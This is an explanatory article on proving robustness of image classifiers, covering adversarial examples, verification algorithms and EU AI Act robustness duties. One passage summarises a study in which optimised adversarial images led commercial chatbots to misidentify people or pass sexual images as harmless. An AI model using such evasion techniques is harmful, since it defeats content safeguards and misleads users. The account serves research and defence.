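# Formal robustness guarantees for image classifiers in driving, medicine and surveillance, and what the EU AI Act requires

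## Why a high test score does not show that an image classifier is safe

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Cars use classifiers to read road signs, doctors use them to help interpret scans and skin photographs, and police forces use related software to search for faces. Almost all classifiers today are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the program's outputs match a set of labelled examples.

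Developers mostly judge a classifier by its accuracy on test images, but a classifier can score very well and still fail when a picture changes slightly. This matters to regulators because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust as well as accurate. Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps performing when its inputs or surroundings change. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) separates the "robustness of what" (which aspect of performance has to hold steady) from the "robustness to what" (which changes it has to withstand). Nobody can check a robustness claim that doesn't specify both. Formal verification means specifying both exactly and then trying to prove the claim mathematically.

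### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide these by 255 to scale them to between 0 and 1. The network processes the list in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and, in the most common design, replaces a negative total with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the program returns the class with the highest score.

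A network small enough to work by hand appears in a university lecture by Urban (2024), *Formal Verification of Machine Learning*. It has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two classes:

- first layer: u = a + b + 4 and v = 0.5a + 0.5b + 3
- second layer: s = 2u + 3v and t = u − v
- scores: s − t − 14 for the first class, 0.5s − 1.5t − 8 for the second

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.75, the first layer gives 5.25 and 3.625, the second gives 21.375 and 1.625, and the scores are 5.75 and 0.25, so the network picks the first class. A road-sign classifier does the same kind of arithmetic with millions of weights.

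### What test accuracy measures

To measure accuracy, a developer keeps some labelled images out of training, runs the classifier on them and counts the right answers. The count stands in for a quantity that nobody can observe directly: the error rate over all the images that the same source could ever produce. Essentially all evaluation in machine learning rests on the assumption that the two are close, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

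Suppose a classifier gets 10,000 test images out of 10,000 right. Its true error rate p need not be zero. If the images are independent draws from the source, the probability of seeing no error in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

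p ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. For 10,000 images classified without a mistake, it gives an upper limit of 3 errors in 10,000. A car that read 200 signs a day at that error rate would misread one about every 17 days. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need three million images classified without a mistake.

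The limit is also an average over classes. If only 60 of the 10,000 images show a rare warning sign, classifying all 60 correctly supports an upper limit of 3/60, or 5%, on the error rate for that sign. This is a particular problem for road signs, because many categories are rare on the road and therefore in the data.

All of this arithmetic holds only for images from the same source as the test set.

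### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built and tested on and the data it is used on. Recht and colleagues tested for it in a case where it should have been smallest. They made new test sets for two standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes), using the original image sources and labelling instructions. Accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5% for the best CIFAR-10 model and from 83% to 72% for the best ImageNet model. Sampling error accounts for about one percentage point in either direction.

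The ranking of the models hardly changed on the new images, and the newer, more heavily tuned models lost less accuracy than the older ones. These results don't support the suspicion that a decade of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder, and found that they could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images. Even a careful team trying to reproduce the original test set did not quite match it, so a manufacturer has much less reason to assume that next winter's roads will match last summer's test set.

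Larger models have reduced the difference but not eliminated it. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a 22-billion-parameter network from 2023 scores 89.5% on the usual ImageNet validation images, 83.2% on the re-collected set, and 74.3% on ObjectNet, a collection of deliberately difficult pictures.

Physical changes can do far more damage. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, tested 44 classifiers on ImageNet pictures that other researchers had displayed on a screen or printed, then photographed under 216 capture conditions. They grouped the conditions by mean accuracy across the models, counting 40% or more as mild. In the worst group, mean accuracy was below 20%.

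Their work also shows that average accuracy can hide many individual errors. The drop in accuracy equals the share of images that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right. A two-point drop could mean that 2% of images went from right to wrong, or that 12% did while another 10% went from wrong to right. If a system rejects answers below a confidence threshold, it may also reject an image it still labels correctly because its confidence fell, even though accuracy is unchanged.

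For road signs, crossing a border can be enough to cause this shift, because designs and surroundings differ between countries. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) say that models trained in one region often fail in others. Their dataset has 454 sign categories from around the world, compared with 43 in the widely used German benchmark. A plain classifier with 43 labels has to give one of them to every sign, including signs that fit none of them.

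### Adversarial examples

The other failure comes from adversarial examples, and it can happen without a new country or camera. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image and searched for the smallest change that would make the network return a label they had chosen, while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In one well-known set of pictures, the altered images showed quite different objects, but the network labelled them all "ostrich".

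Random noise has far less effect. One of their small networks for handwritten digits had a test error of 1.64%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) caused no errors on the training images, while optimised changes with an average size of 0.058 made the network misclassify every one. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so an attacker may not need access to the target network.

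These findings are consistent with the 3/n rule. Szegedy and colleagues describe the adversarial images as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling practically never hits, even though they are close to almost every ordinary picture. A test set measures how often the classifier gets images from the same source wrong, but test accuracy carries almost no information about how close the nearest error is. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) drew the harsher conclusion that networks with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts".

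Researchers have since built adversarial examples for stop signs, faces and medical scans, and the problem persists in models larger than the small networks of 2013. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, optimised images against freely available vision models and then showed them to commercial chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They made hundreds of attempts across six models to get a chatbot to mistake one person for another or pass a sexual image as harmless, and success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. They deliberately used attack methods about a decade old, and they call the underlying problem "still largely unsolved".

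### Local robustness and norm balls

To prove anything about such attacks, one first has to write down which altered images count. Take an image x with correct label y, and let the perturbation set S(x) be the exact set of altered images that the guarantee is to cover. A classifier f is locally robust at x if

f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x).

Class y must score higher than every other class at every point in the set S(x). A certificate is a proof, either absolute or with a stated confidence, that the predicted class is the same throughout S(x).

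S(x) is usually a norm ball, the set of all images within a given distance ε of the original. Most papers use one of two distances.

The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number in the list:

maxᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε.

The standard radius for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. Each colour value can then change by up to 8 steps, independently of the others, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The standard radius for ImageNet is 4/255.

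The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, which limits the total change:

√(Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²) ≤ ε.

With an L2 limit of ε = 0.5, another common setting on CIFAR-10, one colour value may move by 127 steps if the others stay fixed, or all 3,072 values may move by about 2.3 steps each. Neither ball contains the other, because faint changes across the whole image that are allowed in the L-infinity ball can add up to far more than the L2 limit, while the L2 ball allows a strong change in one spot that the L-infinity ball forbids.

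Norm balls are convenient to calculate with, but they match real dangers only loosely. A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels a lot, and turning the camera by a few degrees changes nearly all of them. Both changes usually fall outside the standard balls, even though a driver would still read the sign easily.

### Testing, attacking and proving

Once S(x) is fixed, the experiments with noise suggest that testing random images from it will miss the ones the classifier gets wrong. The L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 around one CIFAR-10 picture contains roughly 17 to the power of 3,072 images, a number with nearly 3,800 digits.

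An attack searches S(x) for an image that the classifier labels wrongly. The standard method, projected gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's error, shifts all the pixels in the direction that increases it, moves the result back into S(x) if it has left, and repeats. Finding an x′ with the wrong label proves that the classifier is not robust around x, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor.

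*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year, none of which came with a proof. Seven appeared strong because the usual attacks could not follow their gradients, but the adversarial examples still existed. Some of these defences passed the image through a cleaning step with no usable gradient. Because the cleaned image is nearly the same as the original, Athalye and colleagues could treat the step as if it did nothing when they calculated the gradient, and the attack worked again. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Four, taken on their own, ended with an accuracy of 0%. They noted that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because an attacker needs only one that does.

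Evaluation has improved since then, but the result still depends on the attack used. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures with ε = 4/255, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a classifier with 69.6% accuracy on clean images, 48.4% under projected gradient descent and 42.4% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The classifier therefore labelled about 60 pictures correctly under projected gradient descent but incorrectly under AutoAttack.

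Most of the strongest defences without a proof use adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 such models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, about six points below the best ordinary model's 99.5%. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, its accuracy falls to 75.28%, so it still misclassifies about a quarter of the images.

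A proof covers every member of S(x) at once. In Urban's small network, let S be the square in which a and b each run from 0 to 1. No unit in the middle layers goes negative on this square, so the replace-with-zero rule never applies, and substituting each layer into the next gives the two scores as 3(a + b) + 2 and (a + b) − 1. Since a + b lies between 0 and 2, the first score is at least 2 and the second is at most 1. The first class therefore wins at all of the square's infinitely many points, and no attack within the square can succeed. In a realistic network, many units switch between zero and non-zero inside the set. Each switch splits the algebra into cases, and the number of cases can become very large. A verification program may therefore report that the property holds, produce a counterexample, or run out of time and return "unknown", as Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) explain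 in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*.

A classifier's true robust accuracy over the chosen set of image changes is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and that also carry a certificate.

### Limits of the definition

Local robustness concerns one image at a time. The next frame from a car's camera is a new image, almost certainly outside every ball checked in advance. A developer therefore still needs statistics to extend the results from certified test images to the road. If all 10,000 test images are correctly classified and certified, then with 95% confidence at most about 3 in 10,000 further images from the same source would fail the robustness test. This bound may not hold under distribution shift, because the new images no longer come from the same source.

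No classifier that gives more than one answer can be locally robust at every possible image, because it has boundaries where its answer changes, and an image close enough to a boundary has a neighbour with a different label. Some of these boundaries are correct, since a gradual change can turn a 3 into an 8. If S(x) is large enough to include images with different correct labels, then giving the same answer for all of them is a mistake.

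A classifier can also be consistently wrong. Urban's formal definition of stability requires the answer on an altered image to match the answer on the original, whether or not that answer is correct. A program that returned "stop" for every picture would satisfy it. Certified accuracy guards against this on test images, which people have labelled. Images encountered in use have no labels, so a proof computed on one can show only that the answer is stable. The classifier is also only one component of the system. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 failed to recognise her as a jaywalker, and its braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision.

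## What the Commission proposed in 2020 and 2021, and what the AI Act now requires

On 19 February 2020 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published COM(2020) 65, a non-binding white paper that set out policy options and invited comments. It published the draft AI Act, COM(2021) 206, on 21 April 2021.

The draft law was expected in the last quarter of 2020, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission publishes its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), but it took longer. The Commission had extended the consultation deadline from 19 May to 14 June 2020, according to *An Intelligent Trust AI White Paper* (2020) by the Irish think tank IIEA.

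### The White Paper's test for high risk

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed binding new rules that would, in principle, apply only to high-risk applications. An application had to meet two conditions to count as high-risk. It had to belong to a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare or transport, and the law would list those sectors exhaustively. The particular use also had to be risky. Hospital appointment scheduling was the Commission's example of a use that met only the sector condition. A classifier that looks for tumours in scans would have met both.

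A few uses, including recruitment and remote biometric identification, would have been high-risk in any sector. Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database.

The think tank cep objected, in its own *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, that this definition was too imprecise to give companies legal certainty, because the Commission had not explained when a risk counts as "significant", a word on which both conditions depended. Some systems, such as autonomous cars, may face situations in which harm to someone is unavoidable, and IIEA objected that the Commission had offered no framework for judging them. It feared that risky sectors would then be slow to adopt AI even where it was safer than people. Robustness rules face the same difficulty, because a sign reader that fails on some altered images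 may still misread fewer signs than a tired driver.

### Robustness and prior checks in 2020

The Commission's first example of a safety risk was an image classification failure, in which a car's object recognition wrongly identifies something on the road and causes an accident. Under the heading of robustness and accuracy, it suggested that the law could require that:

- systems are robust and accurate in all phases of their life cycle, or at least correctly reflect how accurate they are
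- outcomes are reproducible
- systems can deal adequately with errors and inconsistencies
- systems resist both overt attacks and subtler attempts to manipulate data or algorithms

The "or at least" in the first item would have let a developer comply by honestly reporting poor accuracy. Reproducibility is also a much weaker property than local robustness. A fixed network normally returns the same label for the same pixels, but it may return a different label for an image that differs by one step of brightness. The last two items come closer to addressing distribution shift and adversarial examples, although the Commission used neither term in the list.

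The Commission also wanted a prior conformity assessment, a check that a system meets its legal requirements before anyone sells it. The check could include testing, inspection or certification, and could cover the algorithms and the training data. If a product already went through such a check under other EU laws, the AI requirements would become part of that check. The Commission recognised that a system that keeps learning might need repeated assessments, and that a developer might have to retrain a system that failed because of its data.

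### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) condensed the robustness list into Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The proposal dropped reproducible outcomes as a separate item; the closest wording was a duty to perform consistently throughout the life cycle. Providers now had to make their systems accurate and state how accurate they were, whereas the earlier list had accepted either.

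According to European Sources Online, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position on the proposal in December 2022, and the European Parliament did so in June 2023. They reached an informal agreement in December 2023. They signed *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, on 13 June 2024 and published it on 12 July.

Article 15 kept its number and most of its wording, but the negotiators made three relevant changes. They inserted a paragraph on measurement, which moved the paragraph on attacks from 15(4) to 15(5), so a text that cites "Article 15(4)" for adversarial examples is probably using the 2021 numbering. They changed the requirement that systems be resilient to errors to a requirement that they be "as resilient as possible". They also lengthened the list of attacks and added detection and response to the measures against them.

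### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The official wording, which the Commission reproduces on its website as *Article 15*, has five paragraphs.

Under paragraph 1, a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout its life cycle. The paragraph gives no figure. Article 8 helps somewhat by tying all the technical requirements to the system's intended purpose and to the generally acknowledged state of the art. The state of the art is an awkward standard for image classifiers, because even the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison misclassified about a quarter of the images under attack. A provider could match it and still have a system that an attacker can often fool, and the word "appropriate" does not settle whether that is acceptable.

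Under paragraph 2, the Commission must work with specialist measurement and benchmarking bodies to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". Those other metrics could include measures of resistance to attack, though the paragraph does not mention them.

Under paragraph 3, providers must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. If a provider sold Bunzel's model as part of a high-risk system, paragraph 3 alone would require it to declare only the model's accuracy on clean images, not its much lower accuracy under attack. Article 13, on information for users, also requires the instructions to give the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested for, and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Neither article specifies an attack or a perturbation set,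 so two providers' figures may not be comparable.

Paragraph 4 requires providers to take technical and organisational measures against errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise inside the system or in its surroundings. They may use redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Comparing a car camera's reading of a speed limit with a stored map would be one way to comply. Fog, a worn sign and a new model of scanner all seem to fall under this paragraph, though it does not mention distribution shift by name. For systems that continue to learn in use, the provider must also limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs return to it as inputs.

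Adversarial examples come up in paragraph 5, which covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. The provider's solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data
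- model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with a ready-trained component that the developer builds on
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion
- attacks on confidentiality

The list ends with "model flaws", which are weaknesses rather than attacks.

Paragraphs 4 and 5 divide failures by cause. If mud on a stop sign makes a classifier read it as a speed limit, the failure falls under paragraph 4, but if a vandal paints the same marks on purpose, it falls under paragraph 5. A certificate covers every image in its perturbation set, whatever caused the perturbation, so one proof can count as evidence under both paragraphs. The proof does not apply to a muddy sign outside that set, and it does not protect against data poisoning, which happens before there is a finished network to verify.

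Article 15 therefore does not set a threshold or prescribe a method. A provider could rely on adversarial training, a filter for suspicious inputs, a second sensor, a formal proof or a combination of these. Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to setting a pass mark. It requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. In formal verification terms, the provider chooses the set S(x), the radius ε and the share of images that must pass, and must defend those choices.

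There are good reasons for leaving this open. A radius that suits tiny pictures of road signs means little for a mammogram, and a number written into law in 2024 could soon be out of date. But providers can then choose an easy test, and a high certified accuracy at a radius too small to matter could look as good in a technical file as a modest score on a demanding test.

### Two routes to high-risk status

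These requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Under the Commission's published text of *Article 6*, a system can now qualify in two ways, which replace the White Paper's combination of sector and use.

One is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes exam scoring, software that sorts job applications, credit scoring and remote biometric identification, according to the Commission's overview *AI Act*. A provider can argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must then document that assessment and register the system. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

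The other test for high-risk systems is based on product law. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as toys, lifts, medical devices and vehicles. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

Whether a system is high-risk often depends on the meaning of "safety component". In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Commission says a component can qualify either because it has a safety purpose, like a camera system that stops a factory robot when a person comes near, or because its failure would be dangerous, whatever its purpose. A program that tunes a household gas burner to save energy would qualify if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. Lane assistance in a car would qualify if it could steer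 unexpectedly into a collision, even if the manufacturer sells it as a convenience.

The Commission's list of malfunctions includes false positives and false negatives, performance drift, and "misclassification leading to hazardous control decisions". A classifier's wrong label can therefore be the failure that makes a system high-risk. The Commission adds that the failure must be more than a theoretical possibility, so it is debatable whether an adversarial example that nobody has produced outside a laboratory would count.

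Article 6 required the Commission to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it did not publish a draft until May, and it took comments until 23 June. Even the final version will not be binding, as Gowling WLG points out in *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* (2026). The draft predates the amendment of July 2026, which changed some of the rules the draft explains.

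### Sections A and B of Annex I

Annex I has two sections, and the difference between them is large. For products under Section A, the Act's technical requirements apply directly, Article 15 included. The two EU regulations on medical devices are in Section A, so a classifier that counts as a medical device must meet Article 15 if device law sends it to an outside assessor. (The Commission has proposed a reform of device law that could change this.)

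Vehicles are in Section B, along with aircraft, ships and trains. A Section B system can be high-risk, but only a few of the Act's articles apply to it, and Article 15 is not one of them. Most of the articles that apply amend the sector laws so that the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it writes new technical rules for those products.

A lane assistance system can be high-risk, and the Commission uses it as an example, yet its manufacturer owes no duty under Article 15. The robustness requirement will apply to the car only if the Commission writes it into vehicle approval law. By contrast, a dermatology app with a much smaller network may have to meet Article 15 in full. The Act treats the two differently because sectors such as aviation and road vehicles already have detailed approval systems, and a second set of rules could conflict with them. The drawback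 is that a duty to take robustness "into account" is much weaker than Article 15's "shall be resilient".

### How conformity assessment works

Conformity assessment procedures differ mainly in who carries them out. Providers of most Annex III systems assess the systems themselves. Among these systems, only biometric ones may need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to do this.

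For products in Section A, the provider follows the procedure in the sector law and adds the AI Act's requirements. EU product laws build these procedures from eight standard modules, labelled A to H. Under module A, which the Commission describes as suitable for simple, low-risk products, the manufacturer checks the design and production itself. Under module B, a notified body examines the design, and a further module covers production. Under module H, a notified body is involved in both phases through the manufacturer's quality system. For a classifier, the design phase matters most, because copying a fixed network introduces no new behaviour.

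Some product laws, including the one on toys, let a manufacturer use module A only if it has followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Choosing module A does not take a product out of the high-risk category. For a product that contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may use module A only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the AI Act's technical requirements. Until such a document covers robustness, manufacturers cannot use module A for these products.

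A notified body must also be competent in what it assesses, and the 2026 amendment introduced a list of codes to describe that competence. Separate codes cover the kind of product and the kind of technology, including one for systems that process images and video. A body that checks a skin-lesion classifier would therefore need competence in both medical devices and image processing. The codes do not mention formal verification, and they do not guarantee that an assessor can tell a sound robustness proof from a faulty one.

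### What the 2026 amendment changed

The Parliament and the Council signed the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start. The Official Journal records votes on 16 and 29 June, although a timeline from the Parliament's research service, *AI Act* (2025), gives 29 May as the date of adoption.

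The new starting dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for those that qualify through Annex I, a delay of 12 months.

| System | Route | Does Article 15 apply directly? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign reader that controls a car's speed | Annex I, Section B | No, only through vehicle law | Depends on future vehicle rules |
| Scan classifier that device law sends to a notified body | Annex I, Section A | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
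| Software that identifies people in street camera footage | Annex III | Yes, where the use is lawful | 2 December 2027 |

The lawmakers also narrowed the definition of "safety component" because they thought the old one could make too many systems high-risk. A system that serves only the non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer qualifies. Under the next paragraph of the amendment, however, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts. The maker of a sign reader that only shows the speed limit on the dashboard could call it user assistance, but a regulator could answer that a driver who trusts a wrong number may enter a bend too fast. If the reader also sets the car's speed, the maker's argument is hard to defend. A further change excludes products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health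 and safety, such as radio interference.

To avoid duplication, another new provision lets the Commission limit specific duties under the AI Act, including those in Article 15, where a Section A law already gives equal or better protection. The overall level of protection must not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems and duties concerned, so a maker of medical classifiers may not know until then exactly which robustness rules it has to meet.

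The amendment also spells out a link with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that satisfies that law's security requirements can be presumed to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Because that part covers adversarial examples, a provider might make the weak argument that ordinary software security has dealt with them, even though an adversarial image needs no break-in and exploits no programming error. The presumption also applies only to the extent that the provider's formal declaration of conformity covers the requirements in question. Medical devices and vehicles fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, so the issue mainly concerns products such as face recognition software.

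Lawmakers moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must add requirements to the machinery law that reflect those of the AI Act, rather than only take the AI Act into account. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Why the duties start later

The amendment's preamble gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards meant to tell providers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment arrangements. According to the preamble, keeping the original date would not have justified the added costs. This argument has some merit, because a provider that must reach an "appropriate" level of robustness, with no standard to define it and perhaps no notified body to assess it, can spend heavily and still not know whether it has complied.

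The delay arguably only postpones the problem, because the amendment leaves the wording of Article 15 as it was, and "appropriate" is no clearer than before. The new dates are also fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are not ready. The European standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. The lawmakers did simplify the procedure for designating notified bodies. They also let bodies that already work under Section A laws assess high-risk AI for 18 months if they have shown that they are independent and competent. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products begin.

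The delay also increases the number of systems that may never have to comply. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant starting date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A scan classifier that reaches the market in July 2028 could stay on sale for years without any assessment under Article 15. Its maker would have a reason not to retrain it for greater robustness, since a regulator might treat the retrained network as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, including the police, must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

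## Traffic signs: proving that a small network's answer cannot change

Researchers have already tried to prove robustness for traffic sign classifiers, without waiting for robustness rules in vehicle approval law. They used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of photographs in 43 classes. This has turned out to be hard, even though the small pictures and few classes make the task look easier than verifying a classifier for mammograms.

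### The margin between the right class and its rivals

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a perturbation set and tries to prove that the network gives every image in the set the same label. The margin over a rival class is the correct class's score minus the rival's, so a network with 43 classes has 42 margins for every image. If the verifier can prove that all 42 stay above zero across the whole set, it has a certificate.

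Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, wrote such problems for three sign networks in a standard file format. In one of their pictures, the last of the 2,700 colour values is 24, so with a radius of 10 the file allows any value from 14 to 34. The other 2,699 values have similar limits. The file then defines a failure as some other class scoring at least as high as the correct one. The verifier searches for a picture that meets all these conditions. If it finds one, that picture is a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, it has proved that the network's answer cannot change within that radius.

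The difficulty comes from the units that switch between zero and non-zero inside the set. These units apply the rectified linear unit function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without it, the margin would be a single linear formula, and finding its minimum would only require setting each input to its lowest or highest value.

A network with two inputs is enough to show how verifiers deal with this. Let the original picture be x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, and let each value move by up to 0.2, so that x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. The margin over the only rival is

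m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.3.

For the original picture it is 1.1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The verifier has to show that it stays positive everywhere else in the square.

### Interval bounds

The simplest form of bound propagation keeps track of the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. Here x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.7 and 1.5, so the first ReLU leaves it unchanged. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the second ReLU turns this range into 0 to 0.5. The margin is therefore at least

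0.7 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.1.

A negative lower limit leaves open whether the network's answer can change. The limit combines two worst values that no input produces together: the sum falls to 0.7 only if x₁ is 0.4, and the difference rises to 0.5 only if x₁ is 0.8. Interval bounds lose the information that the two units share their inputs. In a deep network this loss builds up from layer to layer, and the final limits can become too wide to be useful.

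### Linear bounds

Linear bounds keep the connection to the inputs. Between −0.3 and 0.5, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line that joins its end points, (−0.3, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The equation of that line is 0.625z + 0.1875. The second ReLU is subtracted in the margin, so putting the line in its place can only lower the result:

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.625(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1875 − 0.3 = 0.375x₁ + 1.625x₂ − 0.4875.

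Both coefficients are positive, so the right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, where it equals 0.15. The margin is at least 0.15 on the whole square, so the label cannot change.

For a larger network, the verifier starts at the margin and makes the same kind of substitution layer by layer until only pixel values remain. Where a ReLU adds to the margin, the verifier needs a line below the graph instead of above it, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 will do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, which adjusts these slopes (the α in its name) step by step to raise the final bound.

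### Branch and bound

The linear bound of 0.15 is valid but lower than the true minimum. The verifier can find the exact minimum by splitting the second ReLU into its two cases.

If x₁ ≥ x₂, the ReLU outputs x₁ − x₂, and the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.3 = 2x₂ − 0.3. Since x₂ is at least 0.3, the margin is at least 0.3. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the ReLU outputs zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.3, which is at least 0.4 on the square. The true minimum is therefore 0.3, reached at x₁ = 0.4, x₂ = 0.3.

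The limit of 0.4 is too low because it occurs at a corner where x₁ is greater than x₂, and this case requires x₁ ≤ x₂. α,β-CROWN uses that condition by adding β(x₁ − x₂) to the margin, with β zero or positive. The added term is never positive when x₁ ≤ x₂, so the minimum of the sum is still a valid lower limit on the margin. For β up to 1 that minimum is 0.4 + 0.1β, and β = 1 gives 0.5, the exact minimum for the case.

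Splitting was unnecessary here, but it would be needed if the constant in the margin were 0.5 instead of 0.3. The linear bound would then drop to −0.05 and prove nothing, while splitting would still give a bound of 0.1. If the constant were 0.7, the margin at x₁ = 0.4, x₂ = 0.3 would be −0.1, and that point would be a counterexample.

Branch and bound repeats this on a large scale. The verifier computes a linear bound, and if the bound is not positive, it picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases and bounds each one. It discards every case with a positive bound and keeps splitting the rest. With k such ReLUs there can be 2ᵏ cases, more than a billion for k = 30, so success depends on bounds tight enough to remove most cases early.

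A verifier can also split the inputs. If it cuts the range of x₁ at 0.6, even interval bounds give a margin of at least 0.1 in each part. But halving the range of every colour value in a 30 by 30 picture would produce 2²⁷⁰⁰ pieces. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs when the problem is small and ReLUs when the network is larger.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

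A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it reports a proof. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, because it may return "unknown" for a robust network, as the interval bounds did above. Adding branch and bound makes the method complete for ReLU networks. Once every unit is fixed in one of its two cases, the margin is linear and the verifier can find its exact minimum, so with enough time the search always ends in a proof or a counterexample.

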